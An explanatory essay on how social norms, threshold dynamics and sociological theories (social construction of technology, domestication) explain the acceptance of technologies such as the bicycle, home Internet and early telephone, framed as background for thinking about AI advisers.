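# How social norms shaped the adoption of past information technologies, and what they suggest for AI advisers

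## How can a social norm decide whether a technology is adopted?

Social norms are rules of behaviour that people follow because they believe others follow them and think they should. They govern queuing and table manners, but also the use of machines, such as where one may take a telephone call, whom one may film and when it is rude to look at a screen. New information technologies have fared very differently under such norms. Americans fought for years over caller ID, which displays a caller's number before anyone answers, and then came to treat it as an ordinary part of the telephone. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, also drew objections, and Google withdrew it from sale to the public.

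The same uncertainty now applies to AI advisers. An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults about what to believe, say or do, such as a chatbot asked how to word a resignation letter. An always-on AI adviser continuously picks up sound or images from its user's surroundings, for example through a pendant or glasses, and may speak unprompted. It therefore involves bystanders, people affected by a device that someone else chose to use. Typing a question at home usually involves no bystanders, but other people may still find out and think less of the person who asked.

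### What counts as a social norm

Showing that a social norm was at work takes more than finding complaints about a new device in a newspaper archive. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe two things: that most of the people who matter to them follow it (an empirical expectation), and that most of those people think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). If people lose either belief, they stop conforming. For example, a dinner guest who sees everyone else at the table scrolling may well take out a phone too, while still thinking it rude.

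Bicchieri calls the people who matter to someone's choice the reference network, and they need not be nearby. A young woman in Philadelphia who wears very high heels is thinking of fashionable people in her own city, or of characters in a television series, and probably does not care what women wear in New Orleans. The same device can therefore be respectable in one network and embarrassing in another.

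"Prefer" here means what a person would choose, all things considered, so someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. Similarly, a person may like a gadget, own it, and prefer to leave it in a drawer, which is one reason to be wary of surveys that ask only whether people like a product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes 1969 research on racial discrimination in which people's conduct depended mainly on what they believed society expected of them, rather than on what they personally thought was right.

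Several other things can lead people to adopt or avoid a technology, and they are easy to mistake for norms. Law is the simplest to distinguish. In Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), legal rules are backed by formal sanctions, while the penalties for breaking a social norm are informal and range from gossip to ostracism. Law and social esteem can also conflict. Montaigne complained in the sixteenth century that French laws reserving velvet and gold lace for princes only made everyone else keener to wear them.

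Usefulness and taste influence each person independently of what others do. People put up umbrellas because it is raining, and would do so even if nobody else did. Bicchieri calls such a pattern a custom, and much buying of technology is like this. Price also limits what people buy, regardless of what their neighbours think. A friend who calls a gadget a waste of money is offering advice, and is unlikely to shun anyone for ignoring it.

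Fashion and coordination are harder to tell apart from norms, because in both cases people's choices do depend on what others do. A telephone is of little use to someone whose friends have none, so each person has a reason to wait for others that has nothing to do with approval. Bicchieri calls a pattern that depends only on empirical expectations a descriptive norm, and it can be recognized by the fact that nobody reproaches the people who don't follow it. Moral conviction is at the other extreme because it doesn't depend on other people. Someone who holds it might refuse to record a stranger even if everybody else did it. The same rule can be a moral one for one person and a social norm for another.

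Norms that forbid something are also hard to detect. If a rule against wearing a device in company is working well, hardly anyone wears it in company. An observer would see the same thing if the device were useless or overpriced. Only evidence about what people believed, and what they thought others believed, can distinguish between these explanations.

### The same call in a concert hall and a shopping mall

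Norms apply to types of situation. Bicchieri's definition requires people to know that a rule exists and that it covers the kind of situation they are in. Whether a technology is acceptable therefore depends on what people do with it and in what setting. In *{Access|Use|Sustain|_}-ability*, Uhde and Haimes (2026) give the example of a phone call that is out of place during a classical concert but perfectly acceptable in a shopping mall, even if the caller behaves identically in both.

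Uhde and Hassenzahl (2021) argue in *Towards a Better Understanding of Social Acceptability* that the acceptability of a phone call depends on how it fits with what people nearby are doing, not only on how it looks to them. In a library, the problem is physical, because the caller's voice breaks readers' concentration. During a date, chatting to somebody else for ten minutes is a problem because of what it means to do so, and it makes a walk in the park pointless however quietly the caller speaks. Technology that let people speak silently would solve the problem in the library but not on the date. In other situations a call can help. One from the grandparents may improve a family breakfast, and on a shopping street, pretending to be on a call is a good way to avoid a salesman.

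These thought experiments illustrate a distinction and do not measure how anyone reacts, but they do count against the common design advice to make the use of a device inconspicuous or hidden. Typing a message silently can look considerate in a lecture but secretive among friends. Uhde, zum Hoff and Hassenzahl (2022), in *Obtrusive Subtleness and Why We Should Focus on Meaning, not Form*, note that guidelines mostly recommend hiding use on the theory that people cannot be offended by what they do not notice. The word "acceptability" also leaves unclear who has to accept the use. Uhde and Haimes point out that some researchers ask users and others ask the people who witness the use, and the two groups can easily disagree.

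Disapproval in some situations can cause a whole product to fail, and much depends on whether users can put it away. Someone who pockets a phone during a concert gives up very little. But a device worn on the face, or one that is useful because it is always on, goes with its owner into the settings where it is least welcome.

### How one person can stop a hundred

Individual reluctance does not directly determine what a group does. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with a model in which each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he listed the spread of innovations first among the model's other uses, and the same arithmetic applies to the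 adoption of a new device.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, each person buys a device once a certain number of others own it. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one resident, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 buys first, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to buy, and those two purchases prompt the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have bought. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would buy, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others.

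In symbols, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have adopted by time t. The share at the next step consists of exactly those people whose thresholds the present share satisfies, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and adoption comes to rest at the first share r, counting up from the start, for which F(r) = r. In the original town one adopter satisfies two people, two satisfy three, and no resting point arrives before 100. In the altered town one adopter satisfies only one person, the adopter himself.

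The average threshold is 49.5 in the first town and 49.51 in the second, a difference no opinion poll could detect. Yet a reporter would describe the first town as enthusiastic about the device and the second as hostile to it, except for one eccentric. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and this applies to the history of technology, where the outcome is often the best-documented fact.

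The effect also appears with a less artificial set of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25 and varied only how widely people's thresholds differed. As the standard deviation rose towards about 12.2, the final number of participants rose gradually to around six. Just past that point, it jumped to nearly 100.

A person's threshold reflects everything that affects the decision, including price and usefulness, so it is not itself a norm. People may also act against rules they sincerely hold. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right and did not much want to do it, but who each joined in because they would have lost status by hanging back. Norms are one of the things that set thresholds. Where people frown on a device, the first user faces the most embarrassment and the fiftieth hardly any, so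 disapproval discourages adoption most at the beginning, when there are few other users. This is consistent with Bicchieri's account, in which people differ in how many others must follow a rule before they feel bound by it.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model by computer, but let people sometimes act before their threshold or fail to act after it. When everyone followed Granovetter's rule strictly and the bell-shaped distribution was at its critical point, a quarter of the simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With an average error rate of only 3 per cent, the groups converged on full participation, most of them within about 25 rounds, because a few people acting out of turn were enough to bridge a gap in the thresholds. In groups of ten, however, the outcome stayed highly unpredictable. A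 gap of one person is therefore a poor explanation for a product's failure in a whole country where interest was strong, but a better one for its failure in a particular office or school.

Granovetter reports a test in which David Dozier used data from 18 Korean villages to estimate women's thresholds for adopting family planning, then predicted uptake in five other villages. The threshold method did far better than standard methods when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter urged caution because some of the information behind the estimates was not available before the events it was supposed to predict. The model is also no help in explaining adoption where most people would buy or refuse regardless of what others did.

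### When people misjudge one another

So far we have assumed that everyone in the town knows what everyone else is doing. In practice, people often do not, and they know even less about what others think. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately accept something but wrongly believe that most others do not.

Suppose ten colleagues could each bring a recording device to meetings. Eight of them don't object to recording and two do. Each of the eight would use a device if at least five of the other nine accepted it, but each guesses that only three do. So nobody brings one, which seems to confirm the guess. If the office held a secret ballot, each of the eight would learn that seven of the other nine agreed with them, and all eight could start bringing devices the next morning without having changed their minds about recording.

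Misjudgements of this kind can be large. In a study of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, which Bicchieri describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords were. A study in Saudi Arabia provides stronger evidence because researchers corrected the mistake and tracked what followed. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated other such men's support. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Busting Misbeliefs to Improve Women’s Well-being*, about 72 per cent of the participants guessed too low, and the average guess was that 63 per cent of the other men in the room agreed. Men who learned the true level became more willing to help their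 wives look for work, even at some cost to themselves. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

The result shows that people can hold back from doing something because they misjudge other people's opinions, even when most of those others would welcome it. It does not prove that a similar mistake has ever held back the adoption of a device, and taking a job is a bigger step than buying a gadget.

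Secrecy makes such mistakes last. Granovetter observed that when early adopters hide what they do, for fear of being known as one of a few, enough people may already have adopted for many of those still waiting to join them, but those waiting cannot know it. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behaviour may survive longer than others because nobody sees who breaks them, and may decay very quickly once it becomes public how many people do.

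### A test for cause

A norm decided a technology's fate only if the outcome depended on the norm, and neither loud complaint nor poor sales can show that. Bicchieri uses winter clothing as an example of behaviour that doesn't depend on what people expect of each other. Everyone in Philadelphia dresses warmly in winter and expects other residents to do the same, but if the neighbours went out in T-shirts, people would stare at them and keep their own coats on. For a technology, the test is whether the outcome would have been different without disapproval if price, function and law had stayed the same.

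An experiment like the Saudi one comes close to answering such a question directly. Historical experiments of this kind are rare, so the next best evidence is a comparison in which approval varied and little else did. Bicchieri mentions that people once saw smoking by women as a sign of debauchery. Women and men paid the same price for the same cigarettes, so if fewer women smoked, price and function are poor explanations, though a difference in taste might still explain it. For devices, the useful comparisons are between groups or periods that had much the same product on much the same terms but thought differently of the people who used it.

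Passing the test shows that disapproval was a cause, but not how large a cause it was. In the altered town, the outcome depended on one resident's threshold, and a small discount for that resident would have let the device spread just as surely as kinder neighbours would have. Disapproval can also act through law and function, which the test holds fixed. Objectors may persuade a legislature to restrict a device, or frighten its maker into redesigning it, and the new law or design then becomes the immediate cause of what happens next. The test will miss that influence, which has to be traced separately, from the complaint to the law or the redesign.

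## How do sociologists explain why people accept or reject a technology?

Sociologists have two main theories of how a device goes from drawing its first complaints to succeeding or failing. According to the social construction of technology (SCOT), social groups settle a device's form and meaning among themselves. Domestication theory describes how people fit a new technology into their homes, routines and values, or fail to. Both theories consider norms alongside other influences. A woman in the 1880s might have stayed off a bicycle because her neighbours would talk, because her skirt would catch in the machine or because she was afraid of falling, and researchers need to account for all these reasons together.

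### A fast machine and a dangerous one

The social construction of technology (SCOT) grew out of the sociology of science, where researchers had begun to explain scientists' beliefs without using the truth of those beliefs as a cause. They wanted the same kind of explanation for some scientists' past belief in N-rays, which do not exist, as for belief in X-rays, which do. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed treating machines in the same way. On this view, a machine's success cannot be explained by saying that it worked better than its rivals, because people have to agree on what counts as working. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, argues that this agreement comes at the end of the process, so it needs to be explained and cannot be the original cause.

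Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard model was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, which had a huge front wheel with pedals attached and a small back wheel. Histories of the bicycle tend to describe a direct progression from this model to the safety bicycle, which has two low wheels and a chain driving the back one. Pinch and Bijker think this progression is visible only in hindsight. People in the 1880s saw many serious rivals, including modified high-wheelers that later writers dismissed as amusing mistakes, though manufacturers sold some of them. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 is prominent in these histories because of its rear chain drive, but it was a commercial failure.

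To explain why some designs survived, a researcher first identifies the relevant social groups, each made up of people who share one interpretation of the device, whether they work for the same company or have never met. For the bicycle, these groups include riders and people who would never ride. The Reverend L. Meadows White described people throwing stones at him, thrusting sticks into his wheels and hurling caps into the machinery, especially when he rode through a village just after school had finished. Pinch and Bijker call these people anti-cyclists and include them in the analysis because the bicycle clearly meant something to them.

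Researchers also divide a group if its members see the device differently. Riders of the high-wheeler were mostly wealthy, daring young men who rode for sport, while convention kept women on tricycles. In 1885 a magazine's advice columnist told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful", and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church on Sunday. The reply suggests a strong norm against women riding bicycles, but it cannot show how many women would have ridden if nobody had minded. Even the practical obstacles were partly social. A skirt could catch in the machine, but women wore skirts because trousers were not respectable. Pinch and Bijker therefore count a change in attitudes to women in trousers as a possible solution, just as they count a new design or a court ruling.

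The next step is to list the problem each group had with the machine. Pinch and Bijker insist that something is a problem only if it is a problem for somebody. The high-wheeler's rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel, and a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars. Women and elderly men considered this the most important fact about the machine, while young sportsmen found some risk appealing. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later account, describes the high-wheeler as two different bicycles, the "Unsafe machine" and the "Macho machine".

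Differences like this are what Pinch and Bijker mean by interpretive flexibility, the fact that one device means different things to different groups. They mean more by it than a difference of opinion, because each interpretation led engineers to build something different. On a high-wheeler the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so the speed over the ground was

v = ωr,

where ω is how fast the wheel turned and r is its radius. A rider's legs can turn only so fast, so anyone who wanted more speed needed a bigger wheel. One turn of a 56-inch wheel, the size on the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, carried the rider about 4.5 metres, while a 40-inch wheel would have managed about 3.2. The bigger wheel also lifted the rider further off the ground. An improvement for the sportsmen therefore made the machine worse for everyone who was afraid of falling, and designers who cared about those people had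 to look for something other than a larger wheel.

### How the air tyre won

Low wheels were safer but shook their riders even on the best roads. Dunlop and other supporters of the air tyre offered it as a cure for this vibration, but nearly every maker of low-wheeled machines had a competing device, usually involving springs. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not consider vibration a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and a reviewer of the Stanley Exhibition, an annual cycle show, expected it to lose air and had heard that it slipped on muddy roads. The public found it hilarious, and messenger boys guffawed at the "sausage tyre" in the street.

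Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed at it until it outpaced all its rivals. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against low-wheeled bicycles with air tyres, and before long no serious racer would ride anything else.

Closure is the point at which dispute over what a device is and what it is for dies down. Pinch and Bijker call the air tyre's case closure by redefinition of the problem. Sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible, though nobody had persuaded them that it was a good cure for vibration. The engineers took longer to accept it, and Pinch and Bijker do not explain how the engineers changed their minds.

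Rhetorical closure occurs when people come to believe that a problem has gone away, whether or not the device has changed. Pinch and Bijker's example is an advertisement for the Facile, a modified high-wheeler, which promised "almost absolute safety". The rider still sat high and well forward, which engineers at the time knew was dangerous. The advertisement is evidence of an attempt at closure, but it doesn't show whether any nervous rider believed it. Dunlop's side, by contrast, had race results that anyone at the track could see.

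Those results are awkward for strict SCOT researchers, who, as Brey (1997) explains in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, avoid using a device's actual properties to explain its success. It is hard to explain the air tyre's success without mentioning that it was fast. Pinch and Bijker reply that nothing forced people to judge a tyre by its speed on a track. A racetrack is not much like an ordinary road, and cyclists could have decided that comfort or grip in the mud mattered more. This is a fair point, but it shows only that the tyre needed a public that cared about speed as well as the speed itself.

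The episode also shows that ridicule can be a weak deterrent. The public laughed at the tyre because of how it looked. The races didn't change its looks, but its looks no longer mattered much once people had a good reason to want one. Approval hardly mattered to racers, because a racer whose rivals had air tyres would lose without them. As in Granovetter's threshold model, each racer's choice depended on what others did, but because of competition rather than fear of disapproval.

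The bicycle as a whole took much longer than one racing season to gain acceptance. Pinch and Bijker date the invention of the safety bicycle to the nineteen years from 1879 to 1898. By 1898, people who heard the name knew that the machine had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* restates their conclusion that women, elderly men and racing cyclists were the crucial groups. Low wheels and air tyres happened to make the bicycle both safer for cautious riders and faster for racers.

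### From the shop to the spare room

Pinch and Bijker's account, SCOT, mainly explains how a technology's design took shape. But people who take a device home may find they have no place or time for it. Domestication researchers follow a device from the first idea of buying it through the years after the purchase, and their main addition to SCOT is their account of those years.

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (2003), in *Information and communication technologies and the moral economy of the household*, a chapter first published in 1992, describe the household as a "moral economy" because its members earn, buy and exchange things according to their own values, which may differ from those of the market and of the family next door. One family may use a computer for games, while others use the same computer for homework or paid work. The computer may threaten the household's routines at first,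 but Silverstone and his co-authors think that the household as often as not ends up changing the computer much more than the computer changes the routines.

Sociologists distinguish four processes, which overlap and influence one another and which Haddon (2007) defines in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*. Appropriation is how people manage a technology's entry into the home. Objectification is where they put it, physically and symbolically. Incorporation is how they fit it into their routines. Conversion is how they present themselves to other people by displaying it.

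The home computer with an Internet connection illustrates all four. Much of the evidence comes from a study of 25 German couples, which Peil and Röser (2023) describe in *Conceptualizing Re-domestication*. The researchers interviewed the couples at home several times between 2008 and 2016. All were heterosexual and broadly middle class, with partners aged 25 to 63 at the start.

Appropriation begins before a purchase, when people imagine what they would do with a device and discuss whether to get it. Some of the German couples had a computer at home for work before they had an Internet connection.

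That history influenced objectification. In 2008 most of the couples kept the Internet apart from the rest of their lives, in a study, basement, guest room or hallway niche. They had no technical need to do this, since wireless networks had been available since 2002 and some couples owned laptops, which they hardly ever moved. They associated computers with work and wanted to keep work out of the rooms where they relaxed.

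Incorporation was easy when both partners went online only a few times a week. If one of them, usually the man, began to spend much longer at the computer, the couple argued about lost time together, such as evenings in front of the television. Couples in which both partners enjoyed the Internet had trouble too, because they took turns at one computer or sat at two computers in separate rooms.

A better example of conversion comes from British research on people who worked from home in the 1990s, which Haddon (2006) reviews in *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption*. Some of these teleworkers deliberately put their high-tech equipment where visitors would see it. Even when nobody was using it, the equipment helped them show that they were really working, and were not unemployed or "just a housewife".

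Conversion can also keep a device out of the house. Haddon reports that some households, mainly middle-class ones, resisted satellite dishes and large television screens because of what outsiders might think. One objection was, "They'd think we're the type of people who watch TV all day!" This evidence is only what people told an interviewer, and some may have just disliked television. Pluralistic ignorance is also possible, if the neighbours were less judgemental than these households imagined.

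Other people in the same research did without a technology for reasons that had little to do with reputation. Poor single parents faced so many other pressures that they did not consider buying a computer. Many people in their sixties and early seventies felt that some technologies were not for them, a view that Haddon traces to their generation's experiences. Others wanted the Internet but had no friends or relatives who could help them with it.

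People also make rules for one another at home. Parents may put a computer in a shared room to see what their children do with it. In a study of middle-class Chinese families that Haddon describes, some parents in small flats gave up watching television while a child did homework in the living room. Such rules can severely limit a device's use even if no one regrets buying it, and they do not show up in sales figures.

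### How a settled device becomes unsettled

After arguing about lost time, many of the German couples experimented with moving the Internet out of the spare room. Some put the computer in the living room beside the television, and one couple put two computers side by side in a combined workroom and dining room. By 2011 a slight majority had brought the Internet into shared space. By 2013 most were also using portable devices around the home, and by 2016 this was the usual way to go online. People went online in bed and on the balcony, or sat together on the sofa while one watched television and the other looked at a tablet.

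Peil and Röser call such a change re-domestication, which they define as "the re-inscription of a medium into everyday domestic life". Household members have to renegotiate how they live with the technology and with each other. Replacing a smartphone with a newer model does not count. Researchers call the opposite change de-domestication. One woman in the German study had used the Internet reluctantly because of her job, and cut her use sharply when she retired.

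Peil and Röser argue that the couples changed their habits because they wanted to do more online and did not want to spend every evening apart, rather than because of new technology. Laptops and wireless networks had been around for years before most couples took any interest in moving their laptops around the home, so the possibility alone was not enough. The argument is persuasive about the delay but less so about the eventual change. Smartphones and tablets spread through these homes in the same years as the new habits, and the study had no comparison group of couples who wanted the Internet on the sofa but could not buy a tablet. Peil and Röser also say that the new devices made the change easier.

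Their other evidence strengthens the case that technology is not the whole explanation, because some couples changed their habits when their lives had changed more than the technology had. New parents were short of time and stuck at home, so they shopped online and used their phones while looking after the baby. Some women had left the Internet almost entirely to their husbands or partners, several of whom had treated it as their own territory. After a separation or the man's death, these women learned to use it themselves. Their earlier lack of interest depended at least partly on how the couple had divided tasks, even though it had looked like a personal preference.

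Television in Germany is a slower example. Commercial channels arrived in 1984 and offered more entertainment and much longer hours. According to Peil and Röser, people took about ten years to make television a bigger part of their daily routines, for instance as background noise for housework. Viewers had wanted more choice and flexibility before 1984, but the law had prevented it. A family that watched little daytime television in 1980 was not necessarily following a norm against it, because there was nothing on.

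People can also renegotiate a technology to use it less. Peil and Röser discuss a study of Moments, a feature of the Chinese app WeChat for sharing posts with friends. Participants had given up Moments for a while and then returned, some with stricter limits on when and where they would look at it. Their acceptance was neither complete nor permanent, and a survey of only whether people used WeChat would have missed these changes.

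### Who gets left out

An early critic of SCOT, the political theorist Langdon Winner, told a conference of philosophers in 1991 that SCOT researchers had opened the "black box" of technology and found it empty. Brey summarizes the complaint in four points. SCOT researchers study how a technology came about but disregard its consequences. They notice the groups that helped construct the technology but not the groups that were affected by it and had no say. They overlook deeper cultural and economic causes, and they decline to make moral judgements.

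Brey thinks most of this criticizes what SCOT researchers chose to study, not their method. A researcher can explain why bicycles have low wheels without studying how bicycles changed village life. In Brey's view, only the point about deeper causes challenges the explanations themselves. Aibar defends SCOT more strongly, arguing that researchers can suspend judgement about which design was better while they investigate why people chose it, without believing that all designs are equally good. Aibar adds that if engineers were never the only people who shaped technology, nothing in principle prevents less powerful groups from shaping it too.

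The point about excluded groups is the most serious for technologies that affect bystanders. Pinch and Bijker included the anti-cyclists, who neither owned nor wanted a bicycle, but the anti-cyclists are in the historical record because they threw stones and a clergyman wrote about it. A pedestrian who disliked bicycles and quietly kept to the side of the road would have left no trace. SCOT researchers who work from historical records would tend to miss such people, even if there were many of them.

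Bijker's later work recommends finding the relevant groups by "rolling a snowball": the researcher asks a few participants who else mattered, then asks those people, and so on. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, explain that this method cannot find groups that the participants never noticed or had shut out from the start. It also does not produce a stable list. The 1984 account of the bicycle relied mainly on two groups of potential customers, while Bijker's 1995 version gave more attention to manufacturers and also discussed Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender.

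Klein and Kleinman's main objection is that SCOT researchers do not explain why some groups win. Diagrams in the SCOT literature show the groups arranged around the device as if each had the same influence over it. Bijker mentions the rhetorical power of speed in the case of the bicycle, but does not explain why speed was persuasive. He also notes that the Edison Company's patents gave it a strong position in electric lighting, but does not ask why only some firms can afford to defend their patents. Klein and Kleinman want researchers to look first at what they call structures, the formal and informal "rules of play" that give some people more resources and opportunities than others.

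Aibar had already conceded part of this, writing that groups are unequal and that closure is usually not a democratic agreement. Bijker responded by adding the idea of a technological frame, which covers the goals, theories, tools and rules of thumb that a group's members share and that limit what they are likely to think of. Klein and Kleinman welcome this as a first step but find his treatment of power too vague.

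Prell (2009), in *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, tested the idea on Connected Kids, an online information system about services for young people in Troy, New York. A city official suggested the project to two university professors after the city closed its youth bureau. Prell interviewed 37 people involved and found the concept of a technological frame so broad that it obscured the obvious explanation for who led the project, which was access to resources. The professors were able to apply for grants, and the National Science Foundation awarded the project $900,000. This supports Klein and Kleinman on the importance of resources, though it is a single case. It also slightly weakens their argument about method, because Prell reached this conclusion partly by listening to what the participants said about money.

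A better answer to the critics came from studying users. In 1996 Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch, one of SCOT's two founders, published a study of cars in the rural United States. As Klein and Kleinman describe it, men on farms adapted their cars to serve as mobile sources of power, while women operated the resulting machines but had no part in redesigning them, because people regarded technical expertise as a man's role. The study shows how users changed a technology after it was manufactured. It also gives a reason why men had more influence than women, and that reason is largely a social norm. Klein and Kleinman rightly call such work piecemeal, but it shows that SCOT researchers can account for differences in power when they look for them.

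Most criticism of the domestication approach has come from researchers who use it. Their early British studies concentrated on nuclear families, and on televisions and computers that stayed in one place. Haddon notes that the spread of portable devices, such as mobile phones, forced researchers to consider people's wider social networks, and that Norwegian colleagues had argued from early on for looking beyond the home. Researchers have since applied the approach to computer hackers' clubs, small businesses and the car in Norwegian society.

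The four processes transfer to these settings fairly well, since a firm also has to buy a device, find a place for it and work it into a routine. The moral economy is harder to transfer. A couple can agree to keep their tablets away from the dinner table and revisit the rule later, but strangers on a train have no such opportunity. A passenger who objects to someone else's device can complain, move or put up with it, but has no say in whether that person's household should own one. Devices that connect one household to many others raise the same difficulty, because the people at the other end have households and rules of their own.

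### Could anyone have predicted the air tyre?

Both theories explain the past much better than they predict the future. Pinch and Bijker describe the function of their model as "primarily heuristic", meaning that it helps a researcher notice what is relevant. Closure makes forecasting particularly difficult because it is easy to recognize only afterwards. Aibar maintains that it is never final. The history of the bicycle, which seemed finished in 1898, supports his view. Klein and Kleinman cite Rosen's research on the continual redesign of mountain bikes, which Rosen connects with more flexible production methods that emerged in the mid-1970s.

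After listing the mechanical defects of air tyres, the reviewer at the Stanley Exhibition predicted that their ugliness alone would probably keep them out of general use. He was right that people found them ugly. A sociologist who had listed every group and its complaints might well have agreed with his forecast, since sporting cyclists, engineers and the public were all against the tyre. The list would not have shown that the tyre was about to solve a problem nobody had intended it to solve.

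Manufacturers of the time were better at predicting demand from women. Convention still discouraged women from riding bicycles, but makers expected them to become customers, and by 1890 another report on the Stanley Exhibition noted how many safety bicycles were adapted for ladies. The makers had identified a group with an unsolved problem and assumed that it would welcome a solution. SCOT can support similar conditional predictions. While an important group has a serious problem with a device, it is reasonable to expect rival designs, legal restrictions or continued protest. Which of these comes first, and whether the group gets its way, depends on power, and questions about power are the ones SCOT researchers have found hardest to answer.

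Domestication supports predictions about a different stage, after a household has acquired the technology. In 2008 the German couples could have given sensible reasons for not wanting the Internet in their living rooms, but a prediction that people would keep it out would have been wrong within a few years. It would have been safer to predict that the couples' arrangements would change, and to look for changes around births, separations and new jobs. But we cannot estimate from 25 middle-class couples in one country how often such changes happen, or how many households will buy a device in the first place. The original British research, which consisted of 20 case studies of families, is an even weaker basis for such estimates, and Haddon observes that many later commentators seem to know only the first of them.

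## How did the telephone become acceptable in the home?

Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone in March 1876, and for about the next fifty years most American telephone companies sold it mainly as a business tool and discouraged people from chatting on it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills*, physicians and drugstores bought telephones to process orders, and business owners installed them at home so that people could reach the owners quickly. By 1900 the country had over a million telephones. Using one for ordinary conversation seemed laughable or rude. One early critic warned against the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line.

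Claude Fischer, a sociologist who wrote a history of the American telephone, told WNYC Studios that companies printed notices in their directories telling customers to keep calls short. Fischer (1990) argues in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* that the older managers, who had come from the telegraph business, assumed people would use the telephone as they had used the telegraph. Even when they sold telephones to households, they had errands in mind. A 1904 handbook for salesmen, quoted by the Small Home Gazette (2019), praised the home telephone because it "shops in all weather, corrects mistakes, and hastens deliveries".

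### Thirty calls in a hundred

Customers used the telephone to chat even when companies disapproved. In 1909 the manager of one telephone company surveyed its calls and classed 30 per cent of them as "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. The manager disliked these calls, and the callers might have described them differently, for example if they were asking after a sick aunt.

Telephone companies had commercial reasons to disapprove of gossip. Many subscribers paid a flat rate, however much they used the telephone. In every hundred calls like those in the survey, gossip would have occupied the lines for 225 minutes, and a company charging a flat rate would have earned nothing extra from it. Some places also lacked capacity. In 1919 New Yorkers made more than three million calls a day, more than the system could handle, according to Sunday Magazine's *Business Before Pleasure on the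 Wire*. An operator had to connect each call, and operators took a year to train. A long conversation on a party line, a circuit shared by several households, also stopped the neighbours from calling anyone.

Subscribers paid a flat rate, so another ten minutes on the telephone cost them nothing. Two companies, one in Indiana and one in Oregon, complained to state regulators that women's long conversations were hurting business, and asked to charge extra for each call. A crowd attended the Indiana hearing, and many subscribers testified that they did not mind how long women talked. The commission decided it could do nothing. Oregon's commission denounced gossip but also refused the charge. The Indiana subscribers had an obvious reason to oppose a new fee, but they were also the people most likely to find a neighbour on the line when they wanted to use it. If there was a social norm against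 chatting, they showed little interest in enforcing it.

Women had good reasons to keep socializing by telephone. Michèle Martin, who wrote a book on the early telephone, told Smithsonian magazine that it gave housebound wives much more company without the work of keeping up appearances for a visit. Fischer's paper on 1890 to 1940 (abstract reproduced in Moazedi, 2020) concludes that companies marketed the telephone first for business and then for housework, but women "appropriated" it for social and personal ends.

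Some companies welcomed sociable callers long before Bell's managers did. After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by the middle of the next decade Bell had only half of American subscribers. The independents attracted customers with much lower, flat rates, which forced Bell to cut its prices and look beyond businesses and the rich (Fischer, 2015, *Robert MacDougall, The people's network*). They also encouraged gossip and even banjo-playing over the wire (Klein, 2014, *Competition in Early Telephone Networks*). Even on Bell's side, a California firm promised in 1911 that the farmer's wife "cannot be lonesome with the Bell Service".

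AT&T, which headed the Bell System, began to change its policy in the 1920s. Arthur Page, who worked on its publicity, explained why to the system's commercial managers in a June 1928 speech, *Public Relations and Sales*. He compared the company's objection to "frivolous conversation" to car makers asking customers not to take the car out "unless you are going on a serious errand". The car industry had spent about $120 million on advertising the year before, and the telephone industry about $3.5 million. Page complained that people now regarded the home telephone as "a necessity and not to be trifled with". AT&T's own directories had encouraged this attitude, and Page warned that it would take a long time to change.

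Fischer attributes the change partly to envy of the car, which people bought largely for pleasure and which was spreading much faster than the telephone. He also attributes it to people from marketing and journalism replacing the old telegraph men.

### When to ring and what to say

People also had to work out how to behave on the telephone, since callers could not see whom they were interrupting. Thomas Edison recommended the greeting "Hello", but etiquette experts thought it crude, like one ship hailing another. In 1910 Bell ran an essay contest, and the winner asked whether anyone would go up to the door of a house and "blurt out 'Hello! Hello! Who am I talking to?'" The essay advised callers to begin by stating who wished to speak to whom.

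Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2023) identifies these words as the prize essay's, while Smithsonian magazine attributes them to a sneering social critic. The difference matters because much of the evidence about telephone norms comes from etiquette writing, and in this case what looked like public opinion was written by the winner of a telephone company's prize.

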